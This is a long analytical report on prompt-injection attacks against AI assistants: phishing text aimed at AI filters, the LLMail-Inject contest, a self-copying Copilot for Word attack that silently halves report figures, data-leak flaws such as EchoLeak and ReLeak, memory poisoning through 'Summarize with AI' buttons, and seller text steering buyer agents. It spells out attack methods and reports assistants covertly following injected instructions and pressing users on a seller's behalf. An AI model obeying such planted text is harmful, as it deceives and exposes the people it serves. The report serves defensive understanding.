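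A person who reads a suspicious email can look at the sender's address, the odd phrasing and perhaps a banner marking it as outside mail. A summary can remove these clues and restate the content in the assistant's usual fluent style, inside software that the employer provides. The reader then can't tell which sentences the sender effectively wrote. A fake security warning doesn't look out of place in a summary, because Gemini also displays real warnings about dangerous content.

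But neither Permiso nor Figueroa measured how people react. An employer could test this by showing the same harmless mock warning to two random groups of staff, in an email for one group and in the assistant's panel for the other, and comparing how many people in each group click. Some people distrust anything an AI writes, so the difference might be smaller than Ahmeti expects.

A false invoice amount can deceive a reader who skips the original email, even without this extra trust. Training employees to ignore security alerts in summaries would help against the Gemini and Copilot attacks but not against the one Gibney tested.

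### Phishing emails written for AI filters

Some language models check whether emails are dangerous before anyone reads them. An attacker can inject text into a malicious email to try to make the model classify it as harmless.

A phishing email sent on 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice notice from Booking.com. Its hidden text told language models to classify the message as benign and described it as a low-risk notice from a business partner. The hidden text also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse filters that check a message's language. SC Media reported in *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* that the security company StrongestLayer had found the email. The email's attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file that contained similar text for AI scanners.

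The email SC Media described is good evidence that an attacker used prompt injection against AI filters in real mail, but not that the injection worked. SC Media doesn't report that the hidden text fooled any filter or that the attack had any victims. To show that the injection worked, someone would have to run a filter on the email with and without the hidden text and find that the text changed the verdict from malicious to harmless. Even then, the attack would do damage only if the recipient opened the attachment on a computer without the 2022 patch.

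Explicit orders like these appear to be rare. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Anna Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime Security report that most attackers they see hide long stretches of harmless writing in the message. Sublime's filter caught a fake cloud-storage notice that contained text from a real Adidas newsletter and a fake health-insurance message that contained a passage from a romance novel. The attackers apparently hoped the harmless text would outweigh the signs of fraud.

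This is data injection because the filler doesn't give the model any instructions. Attackers don't need to know whether a language model will read the email, since the filler could also confuse an older filter. Bertiger and Wescott say the better-known kind, which uses explicit commands, makes up less than 1%, presumably of the prompt injections they see, though they don't specify.

In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Luke Wescott said he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the filler technique in a single week, and added, "We did not see it work." But a security company has trouble seeing its own failures, because the emails it can analyse are mostly those it caught. An email that fooled its filter would look like ordinary delivered mail until someone reported it. The published examples therefore don't show how often the technique succeeds.

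Intent can also be hard to establish. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) describes a phishing email from a real campaign to steal passwords. Far below the visible message was a passage that began with what looked like data about the user's open browser tabs. It continued in the first person, as if an AI were describing how it used the data, and ended by claiming to ignore embedded commands. Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make an AI filter adopt the passage as its own reasoning. Sublime's filter still flagged the email.

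The attacker may instead have accidentally copied the passage from a conversation with an AI assistant that was writing the email's code. The passage begins with a remark about avoiding a type of formatting that very old HTML editors skip. This would make sense as a request to such an assistant, but it makes little sense as a message to a security filter. The published sample isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

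Criminals seem interested in prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on criminal forums for tools that plant prompts in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. An invitation can enter the victim's calendar automatically, where an assistant may read it before the victim accepts. The tools may not work well. In one sample PDF, the instruction was in a part of the file that an assistant might never process. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and suspects that attackers have little reason to switch to them while deceiving people still works well.

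Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on generative AI security at OWASP, a software-security organisation, told ReversingLabs that he hadn't seen evidence of routine, large-scale prompt injection by email.

### Several agents in a row

Some companies want assistants that also draft replies, create tasks and remember earlier conversations, with separate agents for different jobs. A false detail in the first agent's summary could then reach an agent that never reads the original email. Forcepoint built a simulation called *PromptSpy* (Kumar) around this possibility. One group of agents invents a sender, profiles a recipient, chooses a pretext and writes an email. An email assistant then processes the message and passes its results to a conversation agent, which writes summaries and replies.

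The simulation compares a protected mode, in which the assistant works only from validated content, with one in which hidden context also passes down the chain and changes what the later agent does. Kumar presents this as a concept, not a working attack, and gives no success rates, so Gibney's later claim that PromptSpy had demonstrated how attackers can manipulate such chains is too strong. The simulation illustrates where a company might check information as it moves between agents, but not how often real agents would pass on a planted instruction. Chang and colleagues' test on Enron emails is better evidence because their agents ran a malicious script.

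### What 461,640 attempts achieved

Microsoft and its partners ran a public contest in which participants attacked assistants that can send mail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different prompts. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant would summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. They tried to make the assistant send an email that the user had not requested, with specified content, to a specified address. At the hardest level, the content had to include a confidential profit forecast from another message.

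The contest used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with different defences. Some defences tried to detect an attack, while another marked the email text as untrusted. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant received the email, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent exactly the right message. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, had 370,724 attempts, and the assistant received the attacker's email in about 362,000 of them.

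| Result in the first phase | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant received the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant used its mail-sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Message had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 attempts in the bottom left cell count as successes, about 0.8% of the total. The detectors flagged most of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Flagged emails got the assistant to use its mail tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged ones. Forceful instructions seem to be both more effective and easier to recognise, so disguising them makes them less effective.

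The 0.8% understates an attacker's chance of success, because participants could keep trying. Teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 attempts first, and teams that beat a second language model acting as a judge needed an average of 506. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, and about 17% beat all the defences combined.

Participants had some advantages that real attackers may lack. They knew which defence they faced, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and weren't penalised for failing. A real attacker who sent one company 500 test emails might attract attention, though they could practise on their own copy of the same product. However, participants couldn't see the assistant's answers and didn't know the exact name of its mail tool.

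The organisers strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025. Nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini this time. The improvement is encouraging, but the phase was shorter and drew only a quarter as many attempts. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which changes helped.

One successful attack email, written like a note from a stressed colleague, asked for a confirmation to be sent at once, complained that the boss was yelling and offered pizza and beer as thanks. Text classifiers struggled because real colleagues write emails like that. Two versions of Microsoft's classifier recognised only 60% and 68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the mail tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future filters should consider whether an instruction is meant for the user or the assistant, and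 whether the user asked for the action.

The attacks collected in the contest also worked on models that hadn't been part of it, succeeding 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.8%, because here an attack only had to trigger an unauthorised use of the tool. For a test on newer models, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

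The contest didn't score false summaries. Getting a false sentence into a summary might be easier than what the participants had to do, because the attacker wouldn't need to trigger a tool or get an address right. However, Chang and colleagues found the opposite for one crude kind of false answer.

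## Internal copilots that search and write company documents

Internal copilots now write reports as well as searching for the material that goes into them. A false figure in a report can mislead many more people than one in an email summary, because colleagues store the report, quote it and use it as a source for the next one.

A copilot can generally open only what the employee using it can open. In early 2026, a bug unrelated to prompt injection let Microsoft's Copilot summarise emails marked confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite policies that should have excluded them. Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. That is a reasonable answer to worries about employees seeing each other's confidential information, but it doesn't help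 when an outsider's text directs the copilot, because the outsider wants to use the employee's own access.

Copilots also combine material from inside and outside the company. Microsoft's assistant can base a single Word draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). A supplier's brochure could enter the same context as the company's own accounts.

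### Halved figures in a quarterly report

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, used all of this in an attack on Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents. He published the attack as a proof of concept in *Context Collapse, Part 3* on 28 July 2026. He withheld the exact wording and reported no use by criminals.

In his demonstration, Copilot was drafting a quarterly report and searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for source material. It selected a market analysis that contained hidden instructions, even though the file was outside the folder that held the other sources. The user didn't have to attach it. Word removed the formatting before passing the text to the model, so the model received the hidden instructions along with the visible text.

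The injected text included an instruction to halve every financial figure in the report. It also included instructions to copy the whole injected text into the new document and hide it there, described as requirements for tracking sources and keeping the document readable. Copilot followed all the instructions without telling the user. Companies have rules about citing sources and formatting reports, which may be why the model treated copying and hiding the text as part of the job.

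Halving is a good choice for a demonstration because anyone who knows the real figures will notice, but the halved figures would still pass some ordinary checks. Suppose a company has revenue of $8 million and costs of $6 million. With every figure halved, the report shows revenue of $4 million, costs of $3 million and a profit of $1 million. The subtraction is correct, and the profit margin is still 25%. A reviewer who checks only that the numbers agree with each other will find nothing wrong, just as Claude found nothing wrong with Li's inflated budget. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the report with the company's accounts.

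### Why the second file is more dangerous

Måløy then removed the market analysis and attached only the altered first-quarter report as a source for the second-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the new draft and added the injected text again. The attack worked without the attacker's file because the company's own report now contained the instructions.

An employee has some reason to be careful with a market analysis from the internet, but much less reason to doubt last quarter's report from a colleague, who may have read it through and believes it is genuine. Måløy's first piece of advice to customers is to treat outside documents as untrusted, which would have protected the first report but does not protect the second.

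Technical controls that depend on where a file came from have the same gap. In August 2026, Microsoft introduced a preview setting that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting is off by default. Even when it's on, it covers only emails from outsiders, so it doesn't block an infected quarterly report in a Word file from a colleague.

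The second file is also more likely to be retrieved, because a first-quarter report is an obvious source for a second-quarter one. The market analysis had to be relevant to Copilot's task, and an attacker who doesn't know what the company is working on could easily plant a file that isn't.

Finally, the second file makes the attack hard to trace. If someone finds wrong figures in the second-quarter report, its sources lead back to an internal document whose author did nothing wrong and may have deleted the market analysis months earlier. Måløy suggests that generated documents should carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. This record wouldn't stop an injection, but it would help a company find every document derived from the infected one.

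### How far the instructions could spread

Måløy calls the attack an AI worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. It spreads only when someone asks Copilot to draft or edit a document and the infected file enters the context, whereas a conventional worm spreads without help. Its speed therefore depends on how often employees reuse each other's work.

The average number of new infected documents that each one produces is

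R = n × p

where n is the number of later Copilot drafts or edits that use the document, and p is the chance that Copilot follows the instructions and copies them. If six later drafts use a report and the copying works half the time, R is 3, and three rounds of reuse would produce 3, then 9, then 27 new infected documents. If only one later draft uses each report, R is 0.5 and the chain soon dies out. These numbers are invented. Måløy's test shows that p is above zero, and nobody has published values of n or p for a real company.

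A crude change to the figures could also expose the attack as it spreads. Suppose the company's real revenue grows 5%, from $8 million in the first quarter to $8.4 million in the second, but the infected first-quarter report gives $4 million. If Copilot halves every figure again in the next draft, it will show $2 million for the first quarter and $4.2 million for the second, and revenue will appear to have more than doubled. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would probably choose a smaller change, or one that had no further effect when repeated, such as always describing a particular supplier as low-risk.

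Researchers demonstrated self-copying instructions in 2024, before the Word attack, with a worm called Morris II. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* explains how it worked on email assistants. The attacker sends an email containing injected text, and the assistant stores it in the database it searches when writing replies. When a search later retrieves that email, the model puts private data and a copy of the injected text into its reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again. In another version, the researchers hid the text in an image, which made the assistant forward the message to other addresses.

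Måløy credits Morris II and claims only that his attack is among the first public demonstrations of self-copying through documents in a mainstream office suite. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, calls it the first hidden-text attack he has seen that deliberately copies itself. Morris II could spread faster than the Word attack, because email assistants routinely send replies and each reply goes to another mailbox. But the Word attack uses a product that companies have already bought. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

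### Two mitigations in 144 days

Måløy told Microsoft about the problem in March and originally allowed 90 days before publication. He extended this twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy sent Microsoft the injected text, videos and instructions for repeating the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft released its first mitigation, a new version of Copilot's editing feature |
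| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, then succeeded with a new task, changing financial figures |
| 8 June | Microsoft asked him to wait until 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft released its second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy made the attack work and copy itself on GPT-5.6, the newest model available |
| 28 July | He published the attack, which still worked |

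The change to financial figures that made the attack famous first appears in the timeline on 9 April, when Måløy used it to get around Microsoft's first mitigation. That mitigation had blocked one set of words, and Måløy found another within six days. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft opened a second case on 10 April.

The second mitigation, upgrading Copilot to GPT-5.5, is harder to assess. Måløy's successful test the next day used GPT-5.6 and modified instructions, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 resisted the attack. Upgrading the model is not a dependable fix, though, since the attack worked on an even newer one. According to TechRadar, Måløy then offered Microsoft another two weeks to try again.

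Måløy wrote that the attack still worked with all current mitigations in place. After publication, Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Both statements may be accurate if Microsoft meant the specific texts he had submitted and Måløy meant the general method. CyberInsider (2026) reported that the mitigations blocked his original texts but modified versions still worked, which supports this reading. The general method matters more to customers because attackers can choose their own wording.

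Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour in March, so it is well established. The claim that the attack still worked on 28 July depends on Måløy's own testing, which outsiders can't easily repeat without his text, and he may have needed several attempts to make it succeed. The Hacker News found no entry for the Word attack in public vulnerability databases and no separate Microsoft advisory, so a company that follows only those sources would not have heard of it.

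### Can a model inspect a file safely?

Måløy thinks Microsoft can't solve the problem by blocking one text after another. A model has to read a file to judge whether it is malicious, and once the attacker's words are in the context, they can influence that judgement. He compares this to running an unknown program to find out whether it's safe. He thinks adding a second model to inspect the file for the first only moves the problem to the second model, which also has to read the attacker's words and must be about as capable as the model it protects.

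This is a strong argument that inspection by a model can't be perfect, but a weaker one against using inspection at all. In Microsoft's email contest, far fewer teams beat all the defences combined than beat the text classifier alone. Måløy is an expert who worked on one product for months, so his success is poor evidence of how often a less persistent attacker would get through.

Copilot's second instruction was to write hidden words into a new document, and an ordinary program can check the finished file for text that doesn't show on the page, without a model having to judge it. The hireEZ researchers did much the same with résumés. This check would find text hidden in only some ways, and it wouldn't catch the halved figures. But an infected report can infect another only if it contains a copy of the instructions, so removing the copy would stop the spread even if the first report was already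 wrong.

Writing about AI memory in June 2026, Microsoft said that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". It argued that access to memory should be controlled by ordinary, predictable software rather than by instructions to a model.

The advice to users is less convincing. Måløy recommends reviewing attached documents before drafting and checking Copilot's output before sharing it, and Microsoft also tells customers to review what the assistant writes. But reading an attached document won't reveal text that is invisible on screen, and in the demonstration Copilot found the malicious file by itself. Checking every figure against the accounts would work, but it would take much of the time the employee was trying to save.

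### Leaks from the same assistants

Researchers have put more effort into extracting data from copilots than into changing what copilots write. A leak is easier to prove because the researcher can check whether confidential text reached their server. These cases repeatedly show that an assistant with an employee's access can follow instructions in text written by a stranger.

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email containing injected text. When the employee later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email, collected confidential information and put it into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the address, and so the information, to the attacker's server.

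Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The term can mislead because the victim normally still has to ask Copilot for something, so an employee who never used it would have been safe. However, companies that pay for Copilot expect employees to use it every day.

| Flaw | Product affected | What the user had to do | What was at risk | Fixed |
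|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (business) | Ask an ordinary question | Emails and files within the user's access | 2025 |
| Mermaid diagrams, October 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (business) | Ask for a summary of a spreadsheet, then click | Recent emails | 2025 |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Google's Gemini Enterprise (business) | Run an ordinary search | Gmail, calendars and documents | 2025 |
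| Reprompt | Microsoft Copilot Personal (consumer) | Click a link | Personal details, such as files opened that day | Yes |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (business) | Click a link | Inbox, stored files, security codes | June 2026 |
| Crafted web address, August 2026 | Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot (both) | Open a link | Data from connected services | August 2026 |
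| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (business) | Make an ordinary request | Emails, documents, financial information | September to November 2026 |

The weakness isn't limited to Microsoft. Noma Security, which found GeminiJack, planted its text in a shared document, email or calendar invitation. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes the diagram flaw, which the researcher Adam Logue found. Hidden instructions spread across several sheets of an Excel file made Copilot fetch recent emails instead of summarising the file. Copilot then put the emails' contents into a diagram made with Mermaid, a tool that draws charts from text, and clicking the diagram sent them out.

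Microsoft calls both its business and consumer products Copilot, so they are easy to confuse. Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*. The August flaw affected both versions, although the evidence is an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor that published OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

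Accounts also conflict on how serious SearchLeak was. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft rated it 10 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5, or medium, and says that Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, called it critical. The lower score is more believable because it comes with a reason, namely that the victim had to click a link.

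SearchLeak also differs from the other cases because the attacker's instructions were in the web address of a Copilot search page, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* explains. Clicking the link submitted them as if the employee had typed them. Even a model that never followed instructions in documents could have followed these, because it received them as the user's request. The cause was partly a conventional web flaw, which programmers know how to fix.

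Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the researchers behind ReLeak knew of none affected by that flaw. No victims of the other flaws in the table have been publicly reported. For some flaws, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody was harmed. Cloud Security Alliance notes that security software on the user's computer couldn't detect theft through Reprompt, so a victim might never have found out.

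Some flaws both leak information and change answers. In 2026, Måløy reported another vulnerability (CVE-2026-55145) that let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook. According to iTnews, he could change appointment times in a daily summary and get internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker. He also planted a fake result from one of Copilot's tools, and Copilot reported that the organisation was under cyberattack. Microsoft's fix works only if the customer turns on the label that marks external senders. Microsoft fixed most of the other flaws on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything.

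### Closing one exit after another

The three ReLeak attacks give the clearest comparison over time, because the team that found EchoLeak went back to the same product more than a year later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the team, now at Cato AI Labs, used AI agents to write and test malicious emails.

Microsoft had by then restricted where a browser could load images from, which blocked the direct route to an attacker's server. In the first attack, Bing, which was allowed because it is a Microsoft service, fetched the image instead and passed the information on. In the second, Copilot created a file containing a link, and a background service that inspects new files visited the link. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended, and it worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint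 and PDF files. The third attack used Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no access to outside networks.

Microsoft learned of these flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and had patched all three by 15 November. These patches followed a long series of similar ones. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) traces the image trick back to Bing Chat in 2023, when Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and others later needed the same fix. Copirate 365 itself (CVE-2026-24299) also leaked data from Copilot, through web fonts in a page preview, and Microsoft patched it in early 2026, according to daily.dev's *DEF CON Copirate 365 Talk*.

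Each attack needed Copilot to follow the injected text and send data out. Vendors have become good at blocking the data transfer, but Copilot still follows injected text if the attacker words it well. In the ReLeak tests, Copilot rejected a direct order but followed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Måløy's text used a similar disguise. The hackers in TechRadar's headline were researchers, not criminals.

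Microsoft replies that no single safeguard has to be perfect. It told The Register that it blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points" and keeps strengthening its defences. These include classifiers that look for injected instructions, though The Hacker News notes that they may not be available in every Copilot feature. Google also describes its defences as continuous work. The leaks give this approach some support. To steal data, an attacker now has to get past the classifiers, disguise the instruction as ordinary business and find a way to send the data out that nobody has blocked, and it has taken skilled researchers to find each new one.

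Layered defenses help less against the Word attack because it doesn't need to send data out. The halved figures appear in the report that the user asked for, so blocking this output would mean blocking the reports Copilot is meant to write. Microsoft patched every ReLeak flaw within 16 weeks of the first vulnerability report, but after more than 20 weeks Måløy could still get Copilot to write the wrong numbers.

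## Planted recommendations that persist in an assistant's memory

Recommendation poisoning is an attack in which a company plants text in an assistant's memory so that later advice favours its products or website. Text in memory can affect conversations on other subjects, months after the user closed the page it came from, whereas Måløy's infected report could affect only the drafts that used it.

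### What an assistant stores and when it uses it

An assistant's memory is a collection of short notes that it keeps between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), these notes can include the user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as always citing sources. In some products, the model saves notes itself during a conversation. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep.

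Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this as two steps. In the first conversation, the user's input U includes a request and perhaps a document, and the writing step W adds notes to the memory M:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation with a new input U′, the retrieval step R fetches notes and the model G writes the reply y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The document that planted the note is in the model's input when the note is saved, but not when the note later affects an answer. The model then can't tell that the note came from a stranger's web page, and the note looks like something the user wanted. It can also affect answers on other subjects. Many assistants retrieve notes by similarity, as they do documents, so a note that names a company as a trusted source on finance could be retrieved for questions about insurance, pensions or accounting software.

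*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that some earlier attacks assumed the attacker could write to the assistant's memory directly. But an attacker can also get the assistant to save a false memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions.

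They also estimated how often the whole attack would work in systems where a separate program manages the memory. In tests of conversational behaviour, these systems saved, fetched and used the false memory as the attacker intended 41% to 74% of the time. But they had used a program to refine the attack text over many rounds, so a marketing department's first attempt would probably do worse.

### What Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

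A web link can open most major assistants with a prompt already filled in, and the assistant may run it immediately. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

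The researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. Microsoft reports over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries in its summary, but exactly 50 prompts in the body of the same post. The companies included health services, financial sites, recipe sites and a security vendor. Many of the prompts asked the assistant to treat the company as an authority on its subject, and the most aggressive ones put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory.

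Every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Like the applicants in the hireEZ study, these companies wanted a favourable mention from software they expected other people to rely on. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package for CiteMET, a method the search-marketing researcher Metehan Yesilyurt introduced in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (2025). Adding a button can be as easy as installing a website plugin.

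Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any assistant later favoured one of the 31 companies. It illustrates the danger with a fictional finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft says this "isn't a thought experiment", but although the attempts were real, the loss is hypothetical. A rate can't be calculated from the count because Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed. A review of email would also miss buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

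The attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in multiple cases. Microsoft's protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and settings that let users see and delete memories. Separating instructions from content may do little against these buttons, because the link submits the company's words as the user's own request, as in SearchLeak.

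Microsoft also warns that many of these websites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat the website as reliable might treat comments there the same way, so a stranger could use a comment to plant something more harmful than an advertisement.

### From a click in April to a shortlist in July

Suppose an employee reads an article on a software supplier's blog in April and clicks the button to summarize it. In July, the employee asks an assistant for a shortlist of suppliers. The click changes the shortlist only if every step in this table happens.

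| Step | What must happen | What the employee could find |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The button opens the assistant the employee will use in July, signed in and with memory on | The full link, including the request, in the browser history |
| Saving | The assistant saves the note as well as summarising the article | The request in the old chat, and a new entry among the saved memories |
| Waiting | Nobody deletes the entry before July | The entry, still in the settings |
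| Retrieval | The employee uses the same account, and the question brings the note into the context | Possibly nothing |
| Answer | The model gives the note enough weight to add the supplier or move it up | A different shortlist when memory is off |
| Decision | The employee relies on the shortlist without comparing the suppliers independently | A better offer from a supplier that the assistant left out |

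If, hypothetically, saving, retrieval and use each succeeded half the time, one click in eight would affect a later answer. A company that puts a button on every article can benefit from even a low success rate.

The note's effect also depends on its exact wording. Most of the prompts Microsoft published are instructions to trust a company as a source, not to recommend its products. Such an instruction could still help a supplier indirectly, for example if the assistant built the shortlist from the supplier's own buying guide.

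By July, the saved memory may be the best remaining evidence. Microsoft gives security teams searches that find suspicious links in email, Teams messages and click records, but these cover at most the past 30 days. The employee can look through the assistant's saved memories in its settings and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but this is a weaker check because a model can usually produce plausible reasons for recommending a supplier. Asking for the shortlist several times with memory on and several times with it off would be a better check.

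### When the seller writes to the buyer's agent

A seller doesn't need to plant anything in the memory of a buyer's agent if the agent reads the seller's text while making the decision. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a seller could use that text to make the agent act in the seller's interest. The study used proactive agents, which can suggest products and offer further help without being asked each time.

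In each test, the agent considered three fictional products, each with a public record of its features, limitations and cost. The seller controlled only some extra text attached to its own product. This injected text included nothing about the user and changed none of the facts. It contained instructions for the agent to make the seller's product the final choice, connect its real features to whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist.

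GPT-5 was the agent, and six models simulated the user, who could accept or refuse. The researchers ran 144 cases with each simulated user in three environments, with and without the injected text.

| Environment | User chose the seller's product, clean text | User chose the seller's product, injected text | The same, when the product was worse than its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the agent can consult the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 50.0–89.6% |
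| TGL, where a program first decides whether the agent should step in | 15.9% | 62.8% | 12.5–58.3% |
| ProPerSim, where the agent receives stored information about the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 16.7–29.2% |

The first two columns of figures show averages across the six simulated users, and the last shows the range. With clean text, none of the six ever chose the product when it was worse than its rivals.

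One case involved an API gateway, software that controls how other programs reach a company's service. The seller's gateway met the user's basic requirements but cost more than both rivals and had weaker monitoring and documentation. With clean text, the agent recommended a rival and marked the seller's product "Not recommended." With the injected text, it recommended the seller's product because the user's service rarely changed and the user didn't want clients to have to change anything. The simulated user accepted this recommendation.

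The PARE result probably overstates how much the injected text steered users towards the seller's product. When GPT-5 played both roles, the user chose the seller's product in 11.8% of cases without injected text, a rival in 24.3%, and nothing in almost two thirds. The injected text raised the share of cases in which the user chose any product to about 90%. It may have done so partly by making the agent consult the user's notes and write a proper proposal, which would have helped any product. A better control would have told the agent to do this without favouring a seller.

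In ProPerSim, the agent received information about the user either way. When GPT-5 played both roles, the seller's share still doubled from 27.1% to 55.6%, and the rivals' share fell by about half. Better research by the agent also can't easily explain why users started to accept an inferior product.

Wang and colleagues also tested 25 requests that the user had good reasons to refuse, in conversations of up to five exchanges. In one, a software vendor wanted to publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial. The injected text posed as a saved note of the user's preferences, so it did not have to enter the memory store. When the user refused, the agent asked them to reconsider, suggesting that using only a first name would avoid implying that their organisation endorsed the vendor. The user refused again, and the agent accepted the decision.

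As was typical, the agent's advice changed much more than the outcome. When GPT-5 played both agent and user, the agent supported the request at some point in 92% of conversations, up from 32%. But across five pairings of agent and user models, the user fully approved the request in only 12 of 125 conversations, up from 5.

These results come from laboratory tests with simulated users, and Wang and colleagues caution that the rates don't predict what real people would do. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but the injected text also increased acceptance with each of the five other agent models they tried. The seller never sees the user's private information, so a company that looks only for leaked data would find nothing wrong.

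### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

Companies have long written text for machines as well as people, such as meta descriptions, the short summaries in a web page's code intended for search engines. Yesilyurt (2025), in *CiteMET Method Part 2*, compares his notes for AI systems to meta descriptions and says the notes aren't spam. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* likens AI share buttons to social media share buttons because the user chooses to click. De Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, reports that the engineer behind CiteMET said "remember" was never intended to be coercive.

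This defence has some force, because AI companies built both the links and the memory, the request appears in the assistant's input field, and the user can delete the saved note. An assistant also has to find out which companies know about which subjects, and those companies are an obvious source.

The first objection to the buttons is that the visitor agreed only to a summary. A search engine can discount a meta description as the website's claim about itself, but an assistant has much less reason to discount a saved memory, because it looks like the user's own preference. Lasting influence is also the buttons' selling point, and Yesilyurt predicts that early adopters "will dominate AI citations for years to come".

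In August 2026, a Connecticut judge made a broader argument against secret influence when he sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions for AI models in a court filing. Search Engine Journal, a publication for search marketers, quotes Judge Walter Spader Jr. as saying that attempts to influence a decision belong in the open, where the other side can respond. He did not accept the attempt's failure as an excuse. Courts have stricter duties of openness than shops, but the argument also fits a competitive tender, where rival bidders can't answer praise that only the buyer's software reads.

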